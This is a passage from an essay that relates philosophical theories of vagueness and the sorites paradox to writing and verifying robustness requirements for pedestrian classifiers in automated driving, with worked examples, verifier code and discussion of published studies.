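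In the long version of the sorites, every step is a premise. If the line falls between pictures 500 and 501, all 999 conditional premises are tolerantly true, but the ones from 499 to 500, 500 to 501 and 501 to 502 aren't strictly true. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish its conclusion because its premises must be strictly true and these three aren't.

The philosopher Michael Dummett had objected to solutions of this kind, arguing that nobody can give up chaining because it is essential to proof. Cobreros and colleagues reply with a system of proof rules that covers all nine notions of validity. This answers the technical objection, but a reader may still wonder why a proved conclusion cannot always be used as a premise in a further proof.

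### Three truth values

Other philosophers give borderline sentences a third truth value. In strong Kleene logic, a sentence has the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½ (indeterminate). The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the values of A and B. "If A then B" means "not both A and not-B", so its value is the larger of 1 − A and B.

In the example series, "picture 400 shows a pedestrian" has the value 1 and the same sentence about picture 401 has the value ½. The premise linking them therefore has the value ½, and so does every later premise up to the one linking 600 to 601. These 201 premises are indeterminate, the other 798 are true, and none is false. The general principle of tolerance takes the lowest value among its instances, so it is indeterminate.

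The flaw in the argument then depends on which values are good enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If only 1 is good enough, the argument is valid but some of its premises aren't true. If ½ is good enough too, as in the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, all the premises are good enough but modus ponens fails. For example, "picture 600 shows a pedestrian" and the premise leading from it to picture 601 both have the value ½, while "picture 601 shows a pedestrian" has the value 0.

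If ⊥ has the value ½, the abstention requirement has an exact counterpart in the Logic of Paradox, where a conditional is false only when its antecedent has the value 1 and its consequent has the value 0. A classifier with the outputs "pedestrian", "cyclist" and ⊥ therefore meets the requirement if and only if no conditional about two inputs within ε of each other is false. The logic doesn't guarantee this, so an engineer has to require it separately. The logic allows two similar objects to have the values 1 and 0, as in an example from Cobreros and colleagues.

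Athanassios Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, arrives at the strong Kleene truth tables in a different way. He represents a changing thing, such as a pile of sand that gains one grain per moment, as a function that gives its form at each moment when a particular observer is watching. When the observer looks away, the function has no value, and "this is a heap" is neither true nor false for that observer. A thing changes imperceptibly if the observer's verdict is the same at any two consecutive moments when they are watching at both. The verdict can therefore change only across a gap in the watching, which does not violate the condition.

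This condition closely resembles the abstention requirement, since a missing verdict counts as compatible with either neighbour. But the gap depends on the observer, so it could occur while the woman is plainly walking. If an observer watched the whole series without a break, the condition would force the same verdict throughout. Tzouvaras cites research on attention to argue that people watch intermittently. A car's camera need not watch intermittently, and a classifier that abstained only on dropped video frames would abstain at moments unrelated to how the woman was travelling.

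Fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, leads to a different requirement. Suppose that the degree to which the woman is a pedestrian falls evenly from 1 at picture 1 to 0 at picture 1,000. Under the usual rule for conditionals, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, each conditional premise is true to degree 998/999. Each looks acceptable because it is almost true, but the 999 shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. The corresponding requirement for classifiers is that scores differ by at most δ between inputs within ε of each other. A network can meet this requirement everywhere without abstaining. In *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) compare one fuzzy theory with their own approach.

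### Every acceptable line

Supervaluationists, including the philosopher Kit Fine, hold that speakers have left the meaning of a vague word partly undecided, so there are many acceptable ways to make it precise. In the example series, the line could fall after any picture from 400 to 600, which gives 201 acceptable lines. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on all of these lines, and false if it is false on all of them. "Picture 500 shows a pedestrian" is true on 101 lines and false on 100, so it is neither true nor false.

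Each of the 201 conditional premises in this stretch is false on exactly one line and true on the other 200, so none is false. But on every line one of them is false, so the general principle of tolerance is false on all 201 lines and therefore false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts the view, there is some cut-off point but no particular point that is the cut-off. Van Rooij objects that this breaks a classical rule, by which "A or B" can't be true unless A is true or B is. Dummett's more basic complaint was that supervaluationists assume we could draw a sharp line if we bothered to, when in his view words are vague because we couldn't.

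An engineer who agreed with Fine could require the classifier's labels to follow one of the acceptable lines. The classifier would have to label pictures 1 to 400 and 601 to 1,000 correctly and change its label exactly once in between. It wouldn't need to abstain, and requiring it to keep the same label across the whole series would be a mistake. This is the restricted requirement that leaves out the borderline region, plus the condition that the label can't switch back and forth inside that region.

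Alternatively, the engineer could use a committee of classifiers that reports a label only when all of them agree. One might follow the court's rule about scooting and another the annotators' rule about a foot on the ground. If the members' lines cover the borderline region, the system outputs ⊥ on the pictures that people find borderline, rather than on those near one network's boundary. The committee in the example meets the abstention requirement because the last agreed pedestrian and the first agreed cyclist are 201 steps apart. If the members all drew nearly the same line, the gap could be narrower than ε and the requirement would fail.

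The committee can also report more than ⊥. Each member labels picture 500 either "pedestrian" or "cyclist", so "pedestrian or cyclist" is true under every member's labeling, even though the labels differ. Strong Kleene logic would make that sentence indeterminate for a borderline case. Supervaluationism makes it true, which is more useful for a car that must avoid hitting the woman either way.

### A line that nobody can find

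Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can locate. On their view, one of the conditional premises is false and the rest are true. Williamson holds that how people use a word determines its boundary, although nobody can know all the facts about use or how they fix the boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most people find epistemicism hard to believe, as even its defenders admit.

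Williamson explains the ignorance with margins for error. If someone knows by looking that a thing is blue, anything only slightly different must also be blue, since otherwise they would have been right by luck. Van Rooij writes the principle as another weakened form of tolerance: if x is *known* to be P and y is similar to x, then y is P. A robustness certificate establishes the same principle with "certified as" in place of "known to be". Under epistemicism, a classifier should therefore report a label only at inputs where the correct label is known, with a margin of ε to spare.

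If the exact line falls after picture 500, then under the principle nobody can know by looking that picture 500 shows a pedestrian, because picture 501 doesn't. Knowledge therefore reaches picture 499 at most. If the same margin applies to knowing that one knows, one must also know that the neighbouring pictures show pedestrians, so this second kind of knowledge reaches picture 498 at most. Each round removes another picture, and after 500 rounds none are left. Van Rooij shows the same loss in a row of six people of whom three are tall. Two of them are strictly tall, and only one is strictly strictly tall. Robust cores shrink in the same way if we require the neighbours of a core member to be in the core as well.

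The comparison fails in two ways. Williamson's principle gives only a necessary condition for knowledge, so people may know less than the margin permits, whereas a picture is in the core if and only if the label is unchanged throughout its ball. More importantly, someone judging by eye can't remove the margin, but an engineer can use repeated halving to find where a classifier's label changes. A verifier that has certified picture 499 can certify it again without losing any more margin.

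Epistemicism fits the labelling oracle better than it fits the classifier. If "pedestrian" has an exact boundary, every input has a correct label, as the requirement to be correct throughout the ball assumes. An abstention would mean "unknown", because a correct label would exist even though the classifier didn't give it. Williamson suggests that a sentence is false when usage is evenly split, because a sentence is false whenever it fails to be true. If annotators were evenly divided about both labels for picture 500, the woman would then be neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist. Other philosophers dispute this suggestion.

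### Cases considered together

Contextualists think each step of the sorites seems right because the line is never between the two cases that someone is comparing. Delia Graff Fara, the Graff who wrote *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, argued in later work that vague words have exact boundaries that shift with a speaker's interests. Her example is a person choosing a cherry tree for the yard. When the person is considering two trees of nearly the same height, telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth, so they count as the same for present purposes, and if one is tall, so is the other. The general premise is still false, because no single context makes all its instances true.

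A classifier with a fixed boundary can't behave like this, because a verifier that checks every pair of neighbouring pictures will find the one where the label changes. A system that labels pictures in pairs could. It could call pictures 499 and 500 pedestrians when it compares them, and then call 500 and 501 cyclists. Raffman described a similar switch in people who go through a sorites series one case at a time. When they switch, they reclassify the previous case along with the new one, so they never separate neighbours in the same context. The system likewise gives each pair a single label, but the car still receives "pedestrian" at one moment and "cyclist" at the next. Van Rooij raises the general version of this problem. Either the context keeps changing until the last pair, which brings back the contradiction, or it stops changing earlier and leaves a cut-off between two similar cases.

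Haim Gaifman's contextual logic, as van Rooij presents it, restricts tolerance in another way. Applying a predicate to a group of things makes sense only if the group has a clear gap between those that fall under the predicate and those that don't. Tolerance holds within every such group, but a sorites series has no such gap. This resembles checking robustness only at selected test images, where wide gaps separate images with different labels.

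But the gap can be in different places for different groups. In a group of pictures 1, 500 and 501, the last two are similar, so the gap must come before them and they are cyclists. In a group of pictures 500, 501 and 1,000, the gap comes after the first two, so they are pedestrians. No function of a single picture can give both answers, so a classifier that followed Gaifman would need the whole group as its input.

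| Theory | Where the sorites argument fails | Corresponding requirement | What ⊥ would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and Raffman | some premises aren't true | no "pedestrian" within ε of a "cyclist" | neither label clearly applies |
| Strict and tolerant truth | a conclusion can't always serve as a premise | report a label only where it is strictly true | too near the line |
| Strong Kleene logic | the general premise is indeterminate | no conditional about neighbours is false | neither true nor false |
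| Fuzzy logic | each premise is only almost true | scores change little between neighbours | not needed |
| Supervaluationism | the general premise is false, but no particular one is | follow one acceptable line, or report what all of them agree on | acceptable lines disagree |
| Epistemicism | one premise is false and nobody can tell which | report only what is known, with a margin | unknown |
| Contextualism | no single context makes every premise true | one label for cases considered together | not needed |

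### The label itself isn't vague

A classifier's label is not a vague predicate, although the comparisons with strict truth and with margins for error treat it as one. Someone who knows a network's weights and a picture's brightness values can always work out the label, whereas counting a man's hairs may not settle whether he is bald. The number 0.69 is close to the one-feature classifier's boundary, but it has label 0 and is not a doubtful case.

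So "borderline" in the strict and tolerant sense means different things for John and for a classifier. John draws an artificial line because somebody insists, and he might put it elsewhere tomorrow. A classifier's label depends entirely on which side of its line an input falls, so the strip around that line needn't match the concept's borderline region.

In the manuscript *Vagueness from the Breakdown of Fault-Tolerant Models*, the philosopher Siddharth Muthukrishnan (2024) uses robustness to explain vagueness. He argues that words are vague because the models of the world behind them are fault-tolerant, meaning that they keep working when conditions vary. His examples come from physics. A physicist can treat a pendulum as having one fixed frequency as long as the swing is small. The resulting error in the period is about 0.2 per cent for a swing of 10 degrees to each side and about 0.8 per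 cent for 20 degrees. The model gets gradually worse as the swing grows, and physics gives no exact angle at which it stops being valid.

Muthukrishnan traces three features of vagueness to three features of fault-tolerant design. Robust models keep working under small changes, which yields the tolerance principle. Good models degrade gradually instead of failing all at once, which leaves room for borderline cases. When a model does break down, people replace it with another fault-tolerant model, which produces borderline cases of borderline cases. Muthukrishnan does not claim that vagueness simply is fault-tolerance, and he leaves aside vagueness in law and morals.

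This is a plausible account of why people would want words like "pedestrian" to keep applying despite small differences, and engineers want the same of a classifier for similar reasons. But classifiers show that robustness alone doesn't produce vagueness. A network can be locally robust at every clear photograph and still have an exact boundary, because its label doesn't have to stay the same around every input. The label also changes abruptly, even if the score changes gradually. Adding ⊥ provides a single intermediate stage.

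Muthukrishnan's account fits the engineer's vocabulary better than it fits the classifier's label. He looks for vagueness in where a model stops being good enough. The phrase "pictures on which this classifier works well enough" has no exact boundary, even though "pictures that it labels a pedestrian" does.

### The edge of the abstention zone

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a standard objection, that three-valued theories replace the sharp line between true and false with two sharp lines, when vague words don't seem to have any. If it is absurd that a single step turns a pedestrian into a cyclist, it is almost as absurd that picture 400 shows a clear pedestrian and picture 401 a borderline one. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, because "borderline pedestrian" seems just as vague as "pedestrian". The objection also applies to abstaining classifiers. When the one-feature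 classifier abstains from 0.6446 to 0.7446, it labels 0.644 but not 0.645.

The requirement stays consistent despite this edge, because ⊥ matches every label, so a step from "pedestrian" to ⊥ violates nothing. An engineer can adopt it without believing that the step is insignificant or that similar cases must get similar verdicts. But a philosopher who accepted tolerance because small differences can't matter has the same reason to accept it for "clear pedestrian", and the paradox starts again. Cobreros and colleagues concede that their own theory has this problem. They treat similarity as exact, so their borderline cases have definite limits, and they claim to account only for first-order vagueness.

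Trying to extend tolerance to the new edges leaves fewer clear cases. Suppose an engineer adds outputs between label 0 and label 1, such as "probably 0" and "doubtful", and requires inputs within ε of each other to get the same output or adjacent ones. Each intermediate output must then cover a stretch at least ε wide, or two inputs within ε of each other could fall on opposite sides of it. For numbers from 0 to 1 at ε = 0.1, there is room for at most nine intermediate outputs. With nine, there are still ten sharp edges, and at most a tenth of the line is left for the two definite labels.

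Van Rooij's attempt to model higher-order vagueness has a similar result. In his row of six people, two are borderline cases of "tall". If being clearly tall means being strictly strictly tall, four are borderline, and adding another "strictly" makes all six borderline. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury concluded from difficulties like these that a vague concept has no boundaries at all. He thought falling under one is more like being drawn to a magnetic pole than like being put in a pigeonhole.

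If Sainsbury is right, no classifier with finitely many outputs can reproduce the concept "pedestrian", with or without ⊥. Such a classifier can still meet the abstention requirement, which restricts only which outputs may occur close together. An engineer can fully explain why 0.645 gets ⊥ and 0.644 doesn't by citing the trained boundary and the chosen radius, but these don't explain why people hesitate when the woman puts one foot on the pedal.

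## How can a pedestrian requirement be written and checked?

An engineer can first ask people to sort scenes into clear pedestrians, clear non-pedestrians and borderline cases, and then require robustness only around the clear ones. This gives a three-valued specification, with a different requirement for each group.

### Three clauses

Let F be a classifier with the outputs "pedestrian", "not pedestrian" and ⊥, and let x be a photograph of one person. The specification has one clause for each kind of scene:

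Clear pedestrian: for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) ≠ "not pedestrian".

Clear non-pedestrian: for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) ≠ "pedestrian".

Borderline: no demand.

Suppose again that people agree that pictures 1 to 400 of the woman's journey show a pedestrian and pictures 601 to 1,000 don't, and that ε covers one step. The classifier can't label picture 401 "not pedestrian", because that picture lies in the ball around picture 400. Likewise, it can't label picture 600 "pedestrian", because that picture lies in the ball around picture 601. It may change its label anywhere between the two. The sorites argument stops at the borderline pictures because the specification requires nothing around them.

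A classifier that always abstains meets all three clauses, so the engineer should also require the correct label at the clear scenes themselves. As with global robustness with abstention, F can then meet all these requirements if and only if every clear pedestrian scene is more than ε from every clear non-pedestrian scene.

Someone still has to decide which scenes are clear. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 to machine learning, does this with written conditions. A sufficient condition, such as having a standing posture with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, picks out definite pedestrians. A necessary condition, such as being under 8 feet tall, rules out definite non-pedestrians. Someone in a wheelchair fails the first condition but meets the second, so the specification allows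 either output for them.

The paper points out that nobody can define "leg" in terms of pixels any better than "pedestrian", so a program can't check the sufficient condition directly. The condition also fits a cyclist who stands up on her pedals. Annotators' votes avoid both problems, but only for photographs the annotators have seen.

### Six invented scenes

Suppose ten annotators answer the question "Is this person a pedestrian?" with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". A scene counts as a clear pedestrian if at least nine say yes, as a clear non-pedestrian if at least nine say no, and as borderline otherwise. The scenes, votes and outputs in this table are invented.

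| Scene | Yes / no / can't tell | Kind of scene | Outputs that occur in the ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She walks along the pavement | 10 / 0 / 0 | clear pedestrian | "pedestrian" | pass |
| 2. She pushes her bicycle past a parked van | 9 / 0 / 1 | clear pedestrian | ⊥ | pass |
| 3. She pushes her bicycle across the road at dusk | 9 / 1 / 0 | clear pedestrian | "pedestrian", "not pedestrian" | fail |
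| 4. She waits on the saddle with one foot down | 6 / 3 / 1 | borderline | "pedestrian", ⊥ | no demand |
| 5. She scoots with one foot on the pedal | 4 / 5 / 1 | borderline | "not pedestrian" | no demand |
| 6. She rides away | 0 / 10 / 0 | clear non-pedestrian | "not pedestrian" | pass |

The fair summary is that three of the four clear scenes pass and that the requirement does not cover the two borderline scenes. "No violation in five of six scenes" would also be true, but it would count the borderline scenes as successes. Scene 2 passes even though the classifier never identifies the woman, and only an additional requirement that the classifier label the scene itself correctly would reveal this.

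If the engineer required all ten votes, scenes 2 and 3 would become borderline and the only failure would disappear without any improvement in the classifier. So the engineer should set the voting threshold before testing. Ten votes are also a small sample. If 80 per cent of all possible annotators would say yes to a scene, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least nine of the ten sampled will say yes and the scene will count as clear.

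### Borderline scenes and abstentions

Annotators' votes determine whether a scene is borderline, while ⊥ is an output of the network, so the network may abstain on a clear scene or label a borderline one. The classifier abstains on scene 2, which is clear, and gives a definite label throughout the ball for scene 5, which is borderline.

New instructions to the annotators can change their votes without changing the network. If the annotators counted anyone with one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, scene 4 would probably become a clear case of a pedestrian.

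An engineer could make the two coincide by requiring ⊥ at every borderline scene. The network would then have to learn to recognise borderline scenes as well as pedestrians, and it could no longer give any borderline scene a cautious label.

### Leaning towards "pedestrian"

A designer who worries most about missing pedestrians can replace the third clause with a one-sided demand:

Borderline: for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) ≠ "not pedestrian".

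Scene 4 meets this demand and scene 5 violates it. In the series of 1,000 pictures, the label now has to change at the edge of the clear cyclists. Pictures 600 and 601 are each in the ball of a borderline picture, which rules out "not pedestrian", and in the ball of a clear cyclist, which rules out "pedestrian", so F must abstain on both. A classifier without ⊥ can't meet the one-sided variant on this series, because it can no longer change its label among the borderline pictures.

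The variant also makes a car brake more often than it needs to, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how serious this can be. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that its developers built and tested in simulation. Its main requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers divide this into requirements not to miss pedestrians and not to brake for "ghosts", such as a traffic cone that the network mistakes for a person. They rate missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still prevent the collision by braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

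Unlike the clauses above, SMIRK's detailed limits are rates. The system may miss a pedestrian in one image out of five, and may do worse in 1 per cent of five-image sequences. For objects within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. Suppose that the woman scoots ahead of the car for four seconds. The system processes ten images a second, and the network classifies her as a pedestrian in all 40, but the testers count her as a cyclist. Those 40 false detections are as many as the limit allows in 40,000 images, or 67 minutes of driving. The testers could leave borderline scenes out of the count, but that would not change how often the car brakes.

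SMIRK doesn't have to handle this case because its developers left bicycles out of its operating conditions, which allow at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The system also rejects images that don't resemble its training data, and it doesn't brake for rejected images. In a car like that, an output of ⊥ protects the woman no better than "not pedestrian" does. The one-sided variant is therefore cautious only if the car responds to ⊥ with caution.

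*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests one such response, in which a simple rule takes over when the pedestrian detector has low confidence and treats everything less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The paper says this would be unrealistic for all objects. It also suggests leaving obstacle avoidance to a separate, conventionally programmed component that detects objects of any kind. Avoiding a collision with the woman would then not depend on her label, though the car might still slow down needlessly if it predicted that she would behave like someone on foot.

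### Writing the clauses for a verifier

Existing tools can express the first two clauses. Vehicle's tutorial defines a function that requires the correct label to have the highest score throughout a ball. With a small change it forbids one label instead:

```
neverLabelled : Image -> Label -> Bool
neverLabelled image wrong = forall perturbation .
  let perturbedImage = image - perturbation in
  boundedByEpsilon perturbation and validImage perturbedImage =>
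    not (advises perturbedImage wrong)
```

The fourth line limits the change to ε at each pixel and keeps every brightness between 0 and 1. The last line requires that the forbidden label not have the highest score. The engineer supplies one file of clear pedestrians and one of clear non-pedestrians, leaving out the borderline scenes. The keyword `foreach` produces a separate verdict for each picture. The alternative, `forall`, would report only whether all the pictures pass, which is unlikely according to the tutorial.

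The changed function should also be easier to check. In the tutorial's sample run, each picture of a digit takes nine queries, presumably one for each wrong digit. The changed function needs only one, because the verifier only has to search the ball for a picture where the forbidden label beats both other outputs.

Marabou, the verifier behind the language, allows the network to occur only once in a specification, so it can't directly check global robustness with abstention, which compares the outputs for two unknown inputs. The three clauses don't have this problem, since people have already judged x. Marabou also handles only linear arithmetic, so it can use the largest-change norm but not the Euclidean norm, which involves squares.

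### Patterns inside the network

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) criticise "data as specification", the practice of specifying correct behaviour by drawing balls around known pictures. They argue that the balls cover too little. One of their MNIST test images shows a 1, and the nearest training image differs from it by 0.53 at some pixel. But changing that training image by at most 0.2 at each pixel can make the network answer 8. A verifier can therefore certify a ball around the training image only if its radius is below 0.2, which is too small to reach the test image. By their count, balls around the training images cover none of the test images.

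One proposal is to describe each label by a pattern of neurons that are on or off inside the network. In the networks studied, a neuron is on if its value is positive and off otherwise. The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running all the training images of a 1 through the network and listing the neurons that are on for at least a share δ of the images, and those that are off for at least the same share. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state. A verifier can then try to prove that every input that follows the pattern gets the label 1.

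| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

A lower δ puts more neurons on the list, so fewer inputs match. With δ at 0.99, Marabou completed the proof for the digit 1, and the pattern covers 84 per cent of the test images of a 1. The patterns for the other digits cover between 71 and 82 per cent at the same δ, although the paper's abstract gives 84 per cent for MNIST as a whole. Marabou also helped to prove that no input follows the patterns of two different digits.

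The method did less well on CIFAR-10, where the researchers found no usable pattern at δ = 1. For seven images, they combined patterns at δ = 0.9 with balls of radius 0.12 and tried to prove only that each image could not be mistaken for one particular wrong class. They succeeded for three. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for the patterns with the fewest neurons that a verifier can still prove, since these cover the largest regions.

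Patterns for "pedestrian" and "not pedestrian" would leave a region between them that Geng and colleagues call unspecified, where nothing is guaranteed. This region resembles the one in the borderline clause, except that the network determines it. If the network processes a picture of the woman scooting the same way as pictures of people walking, the picture follows the pedestrian pattern and the guarantee covers it, whatever the annotators think. A pattern can also match images that look like nothing. So patterns can extend a guarantee to new photographs, but they can't replace the annotators' votes.

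### Real and spurious counterexamples

Another approach keeps the ordinary requirement and sorts the failures afterwards. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, assume an ideal expert who may give a picture more than one label. When a verifier finds an altered 0 that the network calls a 6, they count the counterexample as spurious if the expert would accept either 0 or 6, and as real if the expert would accept only 0.

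The researchers could not show an expert thousands of counterexamples, so they used a committee of other neural networks to decide which labels were acceptable. For MNIST, a label was acceptable if at least three of nine members chose it, and for CIFAR-10, if at least four of thirteen did. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, then searched for counterexamples in three networks per dataset, with 1,000 images each.

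The paper reports that 6.9 per cent of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples were spurious, but these figures match only the first network in each group, at a radius of 0.03. Across all the networks and radii in its tables, the shares are 5.7 and 3.4 per cent.

The researchers also checked the committee's decisions by eye for those two networks. On MNIST, the committee had called 48 of 695 counterexamples spurious, but 13 of these were real. Of the 647 it had called real, 44 were spurious. In total, 79 of the 695 were therefore spurious, or 11.4 per cent, although the paper gives 12.86. The committee had found fewer than half of these. On CIFAR-10, it had found 8 of the 35 spurious counterexamples.

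They then changed the requirement so that every picture in the ball must get one of the labels the committee accepts for the original. The network satisfies this version around 307 of the MNIST images, compared with 294 under the ordinary requirement. The small gain suggests that most of the failures were real errors, at least for clear digits and small radii. Pictures of people getting on bicycles might give a different result.

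Sets of labels would also improve the borderline clause. If a classifier has many labels, the annotators might accept both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for scene 5. The engineer could then allow either label there and still forbid "lamp post".

### Changes that people tolerate

All these requirements use a radius that an engineer has chosen. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) instead bases the limit on how well people perform. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers had altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes of contrast, and five people judged each one.

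They measured how much visual information each alteration removed, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. For each kind of alteration, they then found the point at which people did significantly worse than on the original pictures. This was 0.84 for frost on ImageNet photographs and 0.48 for random shifts of colour. The resulting requirement is that a network's accuracy on pictures altered up to that point must be no lower than on the originals. A second version, which needs no correct labels, requires the network to keep its own labels about as consistently as it does under the slightest alterations.

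None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Their accuracy fell short by between about 0.1 and 8 percentage points. Some of the failures reflect the high standard of proof. One network lost an estimated 0.45 points when the pictures were noisy, but the uncertainty of that estimate was larger than the loss.

Such a requirement covers much larger changes than a perturbation ball does, and these changes occur on real roads. But it concerns average performance, so a network can meet it while mislabelling some frosty pictures. It therefore guarantees nothing about any particular scene, and for the same reason it doesn't lead to a sorites. The limits also have to be measured again for each image collection, since people tolerated frost only up to 0.61 on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures.

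Like fog, these alterations make a scene harder to see without changing what happens in it, so an engineer can't use the limits to draw the line between walking and riding.

### A radius for each scene

The three clauses use the same ε for every scene, but the right radius depends on lighting and distance. Suppose the woman's shoe differs from the road by 100 brightness levels in sunlight and by 10 at dusk. When she lifts her foot slightly, a strip of road appears under the shoe. At dusk, darkening that strip by 10 levels makes her foot look as if it is on the ground, which can change her label under the annotators' rule. In sunlight, the same darkening is barely visible. Distance matters because, in a camera like SMIRK's, a woman 1.7 metres tall is about 154 pixels high at 10 metres but 19 at 80 metres.

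Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, recommend that a specification for pedestrian detection list circumstances such as pose, activity, lighting and how much of the person is hidden, and then set limits on uncertainty for each driving scenario. An engineer could use this to decide which scenes to treat differently, but not how many brightness levels to allow in each.

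The clauses are less strict than an ordinary robustness requirement because they allow ⊥ inside the ball. A radius is too large for a clear pedestrian only if the ball contains a picture that people would clearly call a non-pedestrian. One such picture proves that the radius is too large, but failing to find one proves little, since a patient person with an image editor may find one that a program missed. Replacing the norm with a distance that always fits people's labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier.

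### Finding the borderline scenes

The borderline region causes a similar difficulty because annotators vote only on the pictures they are shown. When a car meets a new scene, there are no votes to determine which clause applies. A program that always predicted the votes correctly would solve this, but it would already be the classifier the engineer wanted, since it could output "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian" for clear scenes and ⊥ for the rest.

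Engineers can use an imperfect program to choose test scenes, as Schwirten and colleagues did, but the program's mistakes then become part of the specification. If it wrongly labels a clear scene as borderline, the network can give any output for that scene without failing the test.

Votes can mislead even when annotators are careful. Suppose the woman walks behind a parked van and only one leg is visible. Five annotators say yes and five can't tell, so the scene is borderline by the rule above, although anyone on the other side of the van could plainly see that she is a pedestrian. Many of the ambiguous people in street photographs are partly hidden, so the original borderline clause would require nothing around images of many of the people a car most easily overlooks. The one-sided variant would at least forbid "not pedestrian" there.

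Another remedy is to show annotators the frames before and after, so that they see her walk behind the van. Schwirten and colleagues note that public collections usually lack this information. If it were available, all ten annotators might say yes, and the scene would count as a clear case of a pedestrian. The specification would then forbid a network that sees only one frame from calling her "not pedestrian", though half the people who saw only that frame couldn't tell what she was.
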